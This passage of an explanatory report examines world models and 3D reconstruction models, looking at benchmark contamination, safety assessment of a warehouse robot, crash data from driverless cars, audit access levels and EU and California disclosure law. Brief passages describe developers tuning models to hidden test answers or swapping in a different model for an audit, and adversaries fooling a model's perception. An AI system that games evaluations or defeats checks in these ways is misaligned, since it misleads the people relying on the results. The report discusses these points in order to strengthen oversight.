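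The announcement doesn't explain the concern. It may have been contamination, but that is an inference. It would fit the advice because a model trained on test scenes can still work well on new photographs, even though its benchmark scores are unreliable.

The correction to *VGGT-Ω* (2026) changed its results little. The conference and revised versions of the paper both report a score out of 100 for how precisely the model locates the cameras. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the score fell from 29.6 to 27.4 on 7-Scenes and from 38.4 to 35.9 on DyCheck, a dataset with moving objects, but rose from 49.8 to 51.5 on ETH3D. The average over six datasets went from 45.5 to 45.1, and the model stayed ahead of all the competing methods on each one. These changes don't measure the effect of any leak, because two training runs never produce exactly the same model and the new model also works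 at a lower image resolution.

The largest version, with 10 billion parameters, has the same scores in both papers. It produced the headline result, a 77% improvement over the previous best on scenes from an animated film. The repository lists only versions with 1 billion parameters, so outsiders can test the corrected model but not the largest one.

World Labs published its results a week before the new weights came out, so if it did include VGGT-Ω, it presumably used the original version. If that version's scores were inflated, Atlas's real lead would be larger than the table suggests. But the comparison may have favored Atlas in another way, because Atlas received the camera positions as input, while VGGT-Ω works them out from photographs alone. World Labs doesn't explain how it handled baselines that don't take camera positions.

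The repository doesn't identify who raised the concern about VGGT-Ω, but outsiders have what they need to investigate it. They can download the weights on request. Wang and colleagues name 30 public sources of training data, and the list shows two overlaps with World Labs' test datasets. One is ScanNet, and the other is Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated dataset that recreates streets from KITTI. Neither overlap proves contamination. ScanNet, for example, keeps separate rooms for training and testing. In September the team also released its training code and the exact lists of sequences it used from eight datasets, so outsiders can search for individual scenes.

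Even this account is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues also used internal datasets and a private collection of about 40 million videos, from which they produced 800,000 labelled sequences. But an outsider can at least start searching for overlaps, which is impossible for Atlas.

### Failures that follow from the training data

A list of training data also helps testers predict where a model will fail. Wang and colleagues found that particular errors in the training labels caused particular failures. These failures appear only when a new scene resembles a wrongly labelled one. They don't affect most images in standard benchmarks, so the scores may not reveal them.

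In street videos from a nearly still camera, for example, almost all current models of this type tend to place pedestrians inside the nearest wall. The researchers suspect the cause is MegaDepth, a widely used dataset built from tourists' photographs. The software that calculated its depths probably assigned some pixels at the edges of people to the buildings behind them, and models learned to do the same. Leaving out MegaDepth, or recalculating its depths, greatly reduces the problem. A delivery robot that relied on a model with this fault might calculate that the pavement was clear.

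Other failures have similar causes:

- Some computer-generated datasets give thin objects, such as the bars of a fence, the depth of whatever is behind them. Models trained on these datasets may miss the bars.
- In some datasets the depth of a window is the distance to the glass, and in others it is the distance to the objects outside. A model trained on both kinds can behave strangely around windows.
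- ScanNet++, a dataset of indoor scans, contains faulty depths. Wang and colleagues used it early in training, and they attribute VGGT-Ω's sometimes unstable predictions in offices with many monitors to such noise.

The researchers also tested where the model stored some of these errors. VGGT-Ω sometimes treated people as part of the ground. The error disappeared when the researchers averaged some of its weights with those of the older VGGT, without further training. This experiment requires the weights of both models.

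The rules for choosing training data also help testers. Before labelling internet videos to train VGGT-Ω, Wang and colleagues used an AI model to reject clips dominated by mirrors, water or glass, because these produce false surfaces. They don't report how VGGT-Ω handles a wine glass, but a tester who knew about the filter would try one early. A tester of Atlas has no such clues and has to try objects more or less at random.

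Demonstrations are also hard to interpret without the training data. World Labs shows Atlas reconstructing Stanford University's Main Quad from between two and 25 ground-level photographs, then generating views from high above the campus. The Quad is famous and widely photographed. If the training data included aerial pictures of it, Atlas may have recalled the roofs. If not, Atlas worked out what the roofs probably look like, which is the ability a customer needs when their warehouse isn't in the training data. Kang and colleagues' experiments with moving balls showed how much a model's performance can differ between these two abilities.

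Another World Labs example is more reassuring. From one photograph of a garden, Atlas reproduced the garden and invented the buildings around it. It showed the neighbouring cottage correctly after a second photograph and the main house after a third. A model that had memorised the place would probably have drawn the real buildings from the start. Testers can test for memorisation by giving a model one photograph of a place and checking how it fills in the parts that the photograph doesn't show. If it gets arbitrary details right, such as the number of windows on a hidden wall, the place was probably in its training data.

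### Tests on fresh scenes

The simplest way to protect against contamination is to test the model on new scenes, such as factory rooms that nobody has photographed for the internet. The factory's engineers could photograph a room, keep some of the photographs back for comparison, and use a laser scanner or a tape to measure a few distances, such as from a cup to the edge of a table. They should also put an object of known length in the scene, because photographs alone don't fix its scale. After the model has reconstructed the room, they can compare the distances in the reconstruction with the measured ones.

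To find out whether a published score was inflated, a tester has to compare the model's results on fresh scenes with its results on the public ones. The fresh scenes may simply be harder, so the tester also needs a control. This can be a model whose training data are known, or a conventional method that calculates positions by matching points between photographs and is not trained on other scenes. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) compares VGGT with such conventional methods while changing the lighting, blocking parts of the picture and moving the cameras. If the tested model's error rises much more on fresh scenes than the control's does, contamination becomes a more likely explanation.

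To distinguish an average error of 26 on public scenes from 30 on fresh ones at the usual 5% significance threshold, a tester needs about 48 scenes of each kind if errors vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 points.

Outside researchers have already tested several open models. *When Wider Views Fail* (2026) varied how far the camera travelled around a scene. When the views were widely spread, the models VGGT and Pi3X did much worse and produced surfaces unsupported by the photographs, while VGGT-Ω was more robust. A buyer would not learn about these differences from an average score over standard datasets.

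There seem to be no independent measurements of Atlas yet. ifanr's review, published the day after the general release in November, is a hands-on trial that reports no error measurements, but it gives details useful for planning a test. Viewfinder, the tool that reconstructs scenes, accepts up to 64 images. New users receive 10,000 credits, enough for two complete scenes of Gaussian splats at 5,000 each. The 96 scenes in the example above would take 480,000 credits.

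The choice of tool also affects what a test measures. In Chisel, which builds scenes from simple shapes, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon arranges the shapes and repairs objects that float or cut through each other. Atlas then adds the appearance. If a table in the finished scene is the wrong size, the error may come from Gemini rather than Atlas. Viewfinder is therefore better for testing Atlas. But it exports video and splats instead of a predicted position for every pixel, so a tester can measure a table but can't exactly repeat the test that gave the average of 25.3.

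Testers should also record the test date and the model version. World Labs' *Research & Insights* page lists a real-time version of Atlas dated 5 November, a week before the general release. The scores from September may not apply to either.

### Private test sets

Once a new scene is published, developers can train their models on it. An independent organisation could keep a collection of scenes private and use it to test many models, much as Meta's FAIR laboratory withholds the answers to its hardest physics videos. The organisation would need to limit how often each developer can submit, because a developer that sees its score after every small change can gradually tune its model to the hidden answers.

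Withholding the answers gives less protection when the model runs on its developer's computers. Each time a tester uses Atlas through the interface, World Labs receives the test photographs. The company could store them and later train on them, even by accident. The tester would need a written promise that World Labs won't keep the photographs, or would have to replace the scenes after each round.

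Downloadable weights avoid this problem because users can run the model on their own computers. According to Facebook Research, the 1-billion-parameter version of VGGT-Ω needs about 13 GB of graphics memory to process 100 images, which a good gaming computer can provide. A hospital could test it on photographs of its own wards without sending the photographs to anyone.

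## Safety assessment when data, purpose and test conditions are hidden

A factory that has measured a model's errors on its own site still doesn't know how often a robot that relies on the model will hurt someone. An engineer has to establish what the robot is for, how it could cause harm and how often it does. If the maker tested the robot mostly in simulation, the engineer also has to check the simulator. Someone has to keep monitoring the robot after it starts work, because software and workplaces change.

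In an invented example, a warehouse plans to buy a wheeled robot that takes boxes from shelves and carries them to packing tables along aisles that people also use. The maker trained the robot in its own world model, then ran a million test journeys in the same model without a collision. It also reports 300 real journeys without a collision. It has published nothing else. The warehouse has hired an engineer to decide whether the robot is safe enough.

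| Step | The engineer's question | Missing item that stops the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Use and conditions | Did the maker design the robot for aisles with people, wet floors and 20 kg boxes? | Intended use |
| Hazards | How could it hurt someone, and how badly? | Safety tests; architecture |
| Failure rate | How often does that happen? | Test method |
| Simulator | Would a real journey end as the simulated one did? | Training data; weights, or an interface that accepts the robot's commands |
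| Monitoring | Is the robot still as safe after an update? | Weights, or at least notice of every change to them |

Compute is the only item that developers can withhold without blocking any step of the assessment. It would still be useful to know, because a model that needs a large computer may run on a distant server, which delays its answers. If an answer takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 45 cm before it can react.

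### Intended use and hazards

The engineer can describe the warehouse in detail, including the narrowest aisle, the heaviest box and the patch of floor by the loading door that gets wet when it rains. But if the maker describes the robot's purpose only as "logistics and beyond", nobody can say whether operating it on the wet patch is normal use or misuse.

The answer also affects who is responsible after an accident. Zhang and colleagues list questions an investigator would ask, such as whether the company using the system took it outside the setting where its maker had tested it. A warehouse operator can't keep a robot within that setting without knowing what it is.

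Next, the engineer goes through a journey and looks for ways the robot could injure someone, such as dropping a box on a foot or pinning a person against a shelf. The risk depends heavily on the system's architecture. If the same learned model both predicts where people will walk and decides when to brake, one mistake can be enough to injure someone. A separate laser scanner that cuts the power whenever something comes within a metre makes a wrong prediction much less dangerous.

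Some developers publish tests of whether a robot's AI can identify danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests how well AI models judge whether instructions and situations are safe, and draws partly on hospital records of injuries. A model that scores well would presumably rate leaving a box in front of a fire exit as unsafe. But the engineer can't learn from that score how far the robot rolls after it brakes. DeepMind's video simulations, in which a robot touched a person's hand and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, are closer to what the engineer needs, because the researchers repeated both scenes on a real robot.

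### The safety suit against Figure

A lawsuit accuses Figure, whose humanoid robots worked at BMW, of playing down hazards it knew about. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him abruptly, days after executives heard his safety concerns. He also claims that Figure had rejected several proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

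One of the warnings was that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). The suit also alleges that Figure gutted a safety plan after a funding round. Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the case, covers Figure's fuller statement to CNBC, in which the company called the allegations false and promised to discredit them in court.

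Outsiders can't tell from the two statements whether these claims are true. But part of the dispute is about how hard the robot hits, which engineers can measure. According to the blog post, the suit alleges that Figure 02 produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a skull. A published table of the forces, with the limits Figure had set for each, would show whether that part of the warning was justified.

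Repeating the measurement has since become harder. In September 2026, Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced the end of the Figure 02 fleet. The company had robots jump into molten steel at a foundry in Finland, saying that it needed to protect its proprietary hardware and that taking each robot apart would have delayed its next model. These are ordinary commercial reasons, but anyone who wants to check the forces independently now needs either a robot that Figure has kept or Figure's own records.

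The warehouse's engineer is better placed, because they can borrow a robot and measure how hard it hits with a force gauge, without the maker's help. Finding out how often the robot will hit someone takes much more work.

### What 300 clean journeys establish

If the robot collides in a share *p* of its journeys, and each journey is independent, the chance of 300 journeys without a collision is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

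(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099.

The maker's 300 journeys without a collision rule out a collision rate above about 1%. A robot with a rate just under 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing the test. If the warehouse needs 2,000 journeys a day, that robot would then have nearly 20 collisions a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 journeys are too few to show that.

For small rates, *n* clean trials rule out a rate above roughly 3/*n*. To rule out more than one collision in 10,000 journeys, the engineer needs about 30,000 clean journeys, or 15 days of work at this warehouse. Ruling out more than one in a million takes about 3 million clean journeys, or about four years. A single collision raises the number of journeys required. With one collision in 300 journeys, the upper limit on the rate is about 1.6%.

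The limit also applies only to the conditions that the maker tried. If ten of the 300 journeys crossed a wet floor, only those ten collision-free trials are evidence about wet floors, and they are consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%. If none did, there is no evidence about wet floors. The same problem arises when trials are not independent. If a robot drove ten routes thirty times each, in an empty hall with the same boxes, the 300 journeys may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

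The engineer needs the test method to correct for any of this and to tell whether the 300 journeys were the maker's only attempt or the best of several.

### Whether the simulator is valid

The maker would answer that its million simulated journeys fill the gap. They can do so only as far as the simulation matches reality, and there is a simple way to see how much this weakens them. Every real collision is either one that the simulator would have predicted or one that it would have missed. Therefore

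real collision rate ≤ simulated collision rate + rate of real collisions that the simulator misses.

A million simulated journeys without a collision limit the first term to at most about 0.0003%. But the engineer can estimate the second term only by comparing simulated journeys with real ones. If the maker also simulated each of its 300 real journeys and found no real collision that the simulation had missed, the second term could still be as high as 1%. The limit on the total is then about 1%, the same as without the simulator.

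A simulator is still useful because it can find dangerous situations at little expense, and the engineer can then use the real trials to test those. The engineer can also learn more from each real trial by comparing measurements, and not only outcomes, with the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 80 cm and the real distance on a dry floor is always between 78 and 83 cm, that is useful evidence about dry floors even if the robot never comes near a person. If the real robot takes 130 cm to stop on the wet patch, the engineer has found an error in the simulator before anyone gets hurt.

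Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model understates the risk of skidding in rain and a vehicle trained in it learns to drive too fast. Testing the vehicle in the same model repeats the error. To look for such errors in the warehouse robot's simulator, the engineer needs to run the model on scenes from the warehouse, using either the weights or an interface. The training data would show which scenes to try first. If the recordings contain no wet floors, for example, the engineer would start with scenes near the loading door.

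Public agencies have the same difficulty. An agency that buys a self-driving shuttle has to test it in rare and dangerous situations. This is often practical only in simulation, and the best simulator may belong to the vendor. Zhang and colleagues warn that without access to the simulator, the agency may be unable to tell a robust system from one that works only under conditions the vendor chose. They recommend that agencies relying on a vendor's simulation be able to examine it, and combine it with real-world tests.

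### Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best evidence on what disclosure achieves for monitoring after release, because several companies already run them on public roads and report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo also voluntarily publishes how far its cars drive.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had roughly 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers. Waymo provides lists that let researchers match its figures with individual crash reports in the regulator's database.

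Outsiders have used this openness to do their own analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 and described the results in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police than human drivers did. Injury crashes were down by 81%, close to Waymo's own figure for a longer period. The results varied by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

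The study also shows why a count of crash reports is a poor guide to safety. The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as events such as those in which a person was driving. They judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for a person to report. Of these, 50 involved cars from Cruise and 10 involved cars from Zoox. But neither company's mileage was available, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The companies could have published their mileage without revealing how their cars work.

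Even Waymo's safety record applies only to the conditions in which its cars operate. According to Quartz (2026), they drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways. These figures are therefore less useful for judging safety in a snowy city than in Phoenix.

For about a year, Tesla was the only company to black out the description of every driverless crash it reported to the regulator, according to *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), by the electric vehicle news site Electrek. Tesla argued that publishing the descriptions would harm it financially. In May 2026 it released all 17, and Electrek found that the driving system was not at fault in most of the crashes. In many of them, inattentive human drivers had hit the Tesla from behind or from the side.

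So Tesla had withheld information that was favourable to it. A reader who assumed the worst from its silence, as the unravelling argument suggests, would have been wrong about fault.

The same descriptions also revealed that in two of the crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, a remote operator took over a car that had got stuck and drove it into a fence or a barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that a safety monitor was behind the wheel both times and that neither car had passengers. In May 2026 a third operator, who was helping a car out of a dead-end street in Houston, hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was injured.

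Tesla's crash reports can't show how dangerous remote driving is, because they cover only crashes. This is why every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. To judge the danger, an outsider would also need to know how often operators take over without crashing, which Tesla doesn't disclose. Waymo has told a US senator that its remote staff advise the car but don't drive it. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but says it has used this only in training.

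Detailed reports can also have faults. One report describes a Tesla as having stopped before another car reversed into it, but a separate field lists the Tesla as backing up. A June 2026 letter to NHTSA's administrator, published by the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026), alleges serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety data.

Under the 3/*n* rule, a company needs about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer such injuries than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 0.21 per million miles. Tesla had about 26 driverless cars in three cities at the time of Electrek's June analysis. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would need about 15 years to cover that distance. A warehouse with a few robots can't measure rare injuries by itself either. The robots' maker could combine the records of all its customers if they all count journeys,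 collisions and human interventions in the same way.

### Safeguards that follow the use

A July 2026 brief by Zhang and colleagues, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), bases a policy argument on such difficulties. Rules for chatbots mostly concern what a system generates, and rules for AI agents concern what it may do. With world models, regulators also have to consider whether the learned environment is valid. If a simulated warehouse has the wrong friction, the error affects every robot trained in it and every certificate that relies on the simulation.

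The brief concludes that no existing benchmark, including VBench, WorldScore, WorldArena and LIBERO, is adequate for safety-critical use. A model can score highly but still represent physics poorly or perform badly when conditions change. The brief calls for existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist. It also proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop shared evaluation methods, while the agencies for each sector define the operating conditions.

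Their second conclusion is that safeguards should depend on where a system is used, not on what kind of model it is. One reason is that the types are merging, so companies could easily avoid a threshold written for simulators or planners. For example, World Labs presented Marble as a move into simulation, but the brief lists it as a renderer. If a rule covered only simulators, World Labs could choose the more convenient label. Under a rule based on use, a film studio could generate scenery with Marble almost freely, while a warehouse that trained robots in the same scenery would have to show that the dimensions and physics were right.

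Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, was chief executive of World Labs when the brief was published. The brief discloses this, along with HAI's funding from Nvidia and Google, and states that the authors worked independently. Its argument partly suits a company like World Labs, because rules based on how a model is used put most of the work on whoever deploys the robot rather than on the model's supplier. But it also goes against the company's interests, because it calls for outsiders to run the evaluations and define the test conditions, and World Labs calls its own robot simulation engine proprietary.

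The warehouse uses the robot, but the developer of the world model holds most of the facts that an assessment needs. The robot's maker may not have them either if it bought the model from someone else. If a safeguard applies only at the point of use, the warehouse must provide evidence that it has no power to obtain. The brief's approach can work only if the model's developer also has a duty to provide evidence whenever someone puts the model to a dangerous use.

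### The case for leaving early research alone

Many researchers would object that most world models are far from being used in a warehouse. A model that steers a simulated ant through a maze can't injure anyone, and a full safety file for it would take a far larger share of a university group's budget than of Google's. Requiring the file might also be pointless, since there are no agreed tests to put in it. Zhang and colleagues accept part of this objection, calling a rigid set of rules at such an early stage "premature and ill-conceived".

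AMI Labs has said that it isn't building a product for immediate deployment, so asking for its collision rate makes little sense while the model stays in the laboratory. But the company also says that it will develop applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", including healthcare, and that its systems will plan actions subject to safety guardrails. Hospitals will eventually need evidence that those guardrails work.

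Other teams can also build on a research model long before its developer sells anything, as the Stanford project did with Alibaba's video generator. By then it may be too late to find out what was in the training data if nobody wrote it down. A reasonable compromise is to ask developers of early models only to record the sources of their data and the tests they ran. They could keep these records private, and would face a full assessment only when someone connects the model to a machine that can hurt people.

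### Hidden purposes and military use

A developer that keeps its model's purposes broad or secret may intend it for military use. World models are dual use, with both civilian and military applications. Zhang and colleagues write that a model that guides aid through a disaster zone can also guide a weapon through it. They expect armed forces to use world models to rehearse missions, move supplies and run large numbers of cheap drones. They also note that the US has tried to control AI exports mainly through chips and, briefly, model weights, although an advantage in world models may depend as much on physical data and having many machines in use.

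If the warehouse robot's maker also sold it to an army to move ammunition between vehicles, the robot, the boxes and the world model could be nearly the same, but the safety assessment would have to start again. The robot would be working on mud, a dropped box might explode, and somebody might be trying to make the robot fail.

An enemy undermines the 1% limit from 300 clean journeys, because that limit assumes that future journeys resemble a random draw from the test conditions, and an enemy doesn't choose conditions at random. A pattern of lights that makes the robot misjudge distances might occur only once in a billion ordinary journeys, which is rare enough for a civilian warehouse to ignore, but an enemy who discovers it can produce it every time. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers may target a system's picture of its surroundings instead of its data. They also describe "false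 readiness", in which a simulation makes a plan or machine look better prepared than it is, particularly when the enemy uses deception or interferes with sensors.

Armies have good reasons to keep some of these facts secret, including the point at which a person takes over from the machine. But the brief argues that this secrecy also creates a danger, because opposing forces that don't know how much of each other's behaviour is automatic may misread each other's moves in a crisis.

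To assess its own robot, a civilian buyer needs to know whether the developer changed the model for a military customer, because a version tuned for mud and speed may behave differently in an aisle with people. It doesn't need to know anything else about that customer. The purpose matters more to a regulator, since it determines which tests are relevant. Neither needs the developer to make this information public, and an inspector bound to secrecy could check it.

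### Ways to check without publication

Developers can give outsiders access to a model or its records without publishing anything. Different kinds of access answer different questions about the warehouse robot:

| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | That a particular scene and command produce a wrong prediction | That no such scenes exist beyond those tried |
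| The model's internals | Weak points that ordinary queries would miss; whether certain information is absent | How the physical robot behaves |
| Confidential review of data and records | Gaps in the training data; unpublished test results | Anything that the developer left out of the records |
| An outside test site | How the complete robot performs in conditions that the developer didn't choose | Very low failure rates; performance elsewhere |
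| Event logs | What the system perceived and did before an accident | The risk in situations that haven't occurred |

Auditors need at least query access, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. The paper adds that AI systems suit this method well, since auditors can easily repeat queries and the results match how the system would behave in practice. This is less true of robots, because even repeated queries to a world model about a wet floor show only what the model predicts, not what a robot with worn wheels will do there.

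*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough for a thorough audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so queries can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate how each small change to a camera image would alter the model's prediction, then use those calculations to search for changes that make it fail. For systems that process images, this finds weaknesses much more effectively than unguided search. The auditor might discover, for example, that the model stops recognising a person who wears a jacket with wide reflective stripes. Warehouse staff wear such jackets every day, but few people would think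 to test them.

The internals can also provide evidence that the model lacks certain information. Suppose the engineer trains classifiers to tell wet floors from dry ones using only the model's internal activity, and none succeeds. Then the model is very unlikely to be adjusting its predictions for wet floors. A successful classifier would be weaker evidence that the model does adjust them, because a model can contain information without using it, as Esmati and colleagues found with video generators.

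Casper and colleagues define "outside-the-box" access as access to everything around the model, including its training data, code, documentation and internal test results. A reviewer with this access could settle several of the engineer's questions in a day, such as whether the recordings include wet floors and how many real journeys the maker ran before the 300 it reported. Because the warehouse would have to rely on the reviewer's summary, it should find out who pays the reviewer and whether the maker could veto the conclusions.

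Developers worry, with some reason, that audits will leak their secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators can work out parts of a language model's architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge between them. But the developer can keep the weights on its own computers and run the auditor's analyses there. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and mock data, and the finished tests are then run on the real ones. For more sensitive material, auditors can work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors routinely see their clients' secrets. Casper and colleagues add that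 a company's own employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire those employees.

The time evaluators are given also matters. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week to examine one of Anthropic's models before its release. An engineer who could run 40 real journeys a day with the warehouse robot would complete 280 in a week, too few even for the 1% limit.

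Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine access and time into four levels of assurance. They wrote these for companies with the most capable general-purpose models, but the levels show what a robot buyer could ask for:

- At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks with query access and some internal information. They can find glaring faults, but they take most of the company's statements at face value.
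- The second takes months and includes interviews, samples of the training data and logs, and a repeat of some internal tests. Auditors can detect carelessness and selective reporting, such as a maker that published only its best 300 journeys. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.
- The third gives auditors full access over several years and the authority to examine anything. They can detect most concealment.
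- The fourth is meant to detect even determined deception, using several independent teams and unannounced inspections.

In January 2026 only the first level was in use. Brundage and colleagues expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026 and the others in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and funders invested in them soon.

Audits of the model can't replace an outside test site, where the engineer can wet the floor, load the heaviest boxes and push a dummy into the robot's path. Tests there cover the wheels and brakes as well as the software, but the result applies only to the version that ran. If the robot gets its instructions from the maker's servers, the maker could use a different model for the test. RoboChallenge has the same weakness. At their second level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to build statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to check that customers receive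 the model that passed.

Once the robot is at work, event logs become the main source of evidence. Zhang and colleagues recommend a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, what state it inferred and what action it took. For example, the robot might hit a worker who steps out from behind a shelf. If the log shows that the cameras never detected the worker, the warehouse may need mirrors or better sensors. If the cameras did detect the worker but the world model predicted that the worker would stop, the fault is in the world model.

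If the robot uses latent prediction, nobody can read the inferred state without a decoder. The log would show that the robot saw the worker and kept going, but the investigator would need the developer's help to find out why.

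## What the law requires developers to disclose

The warehouse's engineer can ask the robot's maker for missing facts, but the law determines whether anyone can compel an answer. Legislators in Europe and California wrote their AI rules mainly with chatbots and image generators in mind, so which rules apply to a world model depends on details such as whether it produces video and how much compute its training took. Most of the information these laws require developers to disclose goes to an authority or a business customer, and little reaches the public.

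### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

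The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

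The compute threshold of 10²³ operations is low. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training and costs $2 an hour to rent (both figures are rough). Reaching the threshold then takes about 70,000 chip-hours and costs around $140,000. World Labs has raised enough money that Atlas has almost certainly passed it. For most world models, whether the disclosure rules apply will therefore depend on what the model generates.

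A text-to-video world model is the easiest to classify. If its training passed the threshold, the Commission would normally treat it as general-purpose. Its developer could argue that the model does only a narrow set of tasks, an exception that the European Commission (2025) illustrates with examples such as a model that only sharpens images. A company that advertises one model for films, games, design and robotics would struggle to make that argument. The classification is less certain for a model that generates video only from a photograph and a camera path, because it doesn't take text as input.

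A latent-prediction model outputs lists of numbers, so it fails the test however much compute its training took. In a similar example from the Commission, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations specifically on weather patterns or physical systems falls outside the rules if it can do only narrow tasks. But under the guidelines, a model that fails the test can still count if it is unusually general. If one AMI model could serve all the sectors that AMI Labs names, the company would have trouble calling it narrow. For now, the Act also exempts models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

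A robot policy that outputs only motor commands is probably not covered either. Some policies were built from language models and can still write text, so they fall within the literal wording. Their developers would have to rely on the exception for narrow tasks, as the developer of a speech-transcription model would. A system that generates video and actions together, such as Nvidia's Cosmos 3, is closer to the text-to-video case.

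The duties may apply to a robot maker even if it keeps its world model in-house. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. The warehouse robot's maker might therefore have to document the video model it trained the robot in, even if no customer ever sees that model.

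### Who receives the documents

The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, testing and compute. It has to hand this over only if the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, requests it. The developer must also give a second set of documents to companies that build the model into their own systems. These documents cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

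The warehouse has no right to either set because it only uses the robot. If the maker bought a general-purpose world model and built it into the robot, the maker has a right to the second set. The engineer should ask the maker for that set, although a confidentiality clause may prevent the maker from sharing all of it.

Developers of free, open-source models can skip both sets if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. This exemption ends at 10²⁵ operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Above that level, every developer must also test its model for such risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

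A company that adapts someone else's model usually has none of these duties. It must document its changes only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and it never has to document the original itself. A robotics group that starts from Alibaba's Wan2.2, for example, would normally leave documenting the original to Alibaba. Wan2.2 was released in July 2025, days before the duties began, so Alibaba would have until August 2027 to comply.

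### The EU's public summary of training data

Every developer of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. In the Commission's template, the developer lists the types of data, such as text or video, and gives a broad size range for each. The developer also describes the sources of the data, which can include public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data.

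The summary is mainly for people who want to enforce their rights, especially copyright holders. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Developers can meet this standard by listing their main data collections and describing the rest. This limits the summary's use for detecting contamination. KITTI and DTU, two of the datasets World Labs used to test Atlas, are small by current standards, so a developer could train on them without listing them among its main collections.

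Adobe's *Firefly Video Model 2 Public Summary of Training Content* states that Adobe commissioned new footage from creators and production teams under licence, generated synthetic data itself, and used no publicly available datasets. It gives May 2026 as the latest date of the data. This information would help a film studio worried about copyright, but it would not tell a robot buyer whether the footage shows, for example, cups sliding off tables. Under other relevant characteristics of the data, Adobe entered "N/A".

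### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has no compute threshold. As codified in *Civil Code section 3111*, it applies to developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 and offered to the public in California, whether free or paid. Since 1 January 2026, these developers have had to post a statement on their websites about their training data, and they must do so again before each new release or substantial modification.

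The statement must include a high-level summary of the datasets that addresses twelve topics. These include who owns the data, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The summary must also cover the number and types of data points, when the developer collected and first used the data, how it cleaned them, whether it used synthetic data, and how the datasets further the system's intended purpose.

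The law has applied to Atlas since at least 12 November 2026, when World Labs opened it to everyone. It probably doesn't cover AMI's latent models or most robot policies, because it defines generative AI as AI that produces synthetic content such as text, images, video or audio. The law also exempts systems built for national security or defence and offered only to a federal entity. A company that sells one version of a world model to the public and another to the army could therefore post a statement about only the public version.

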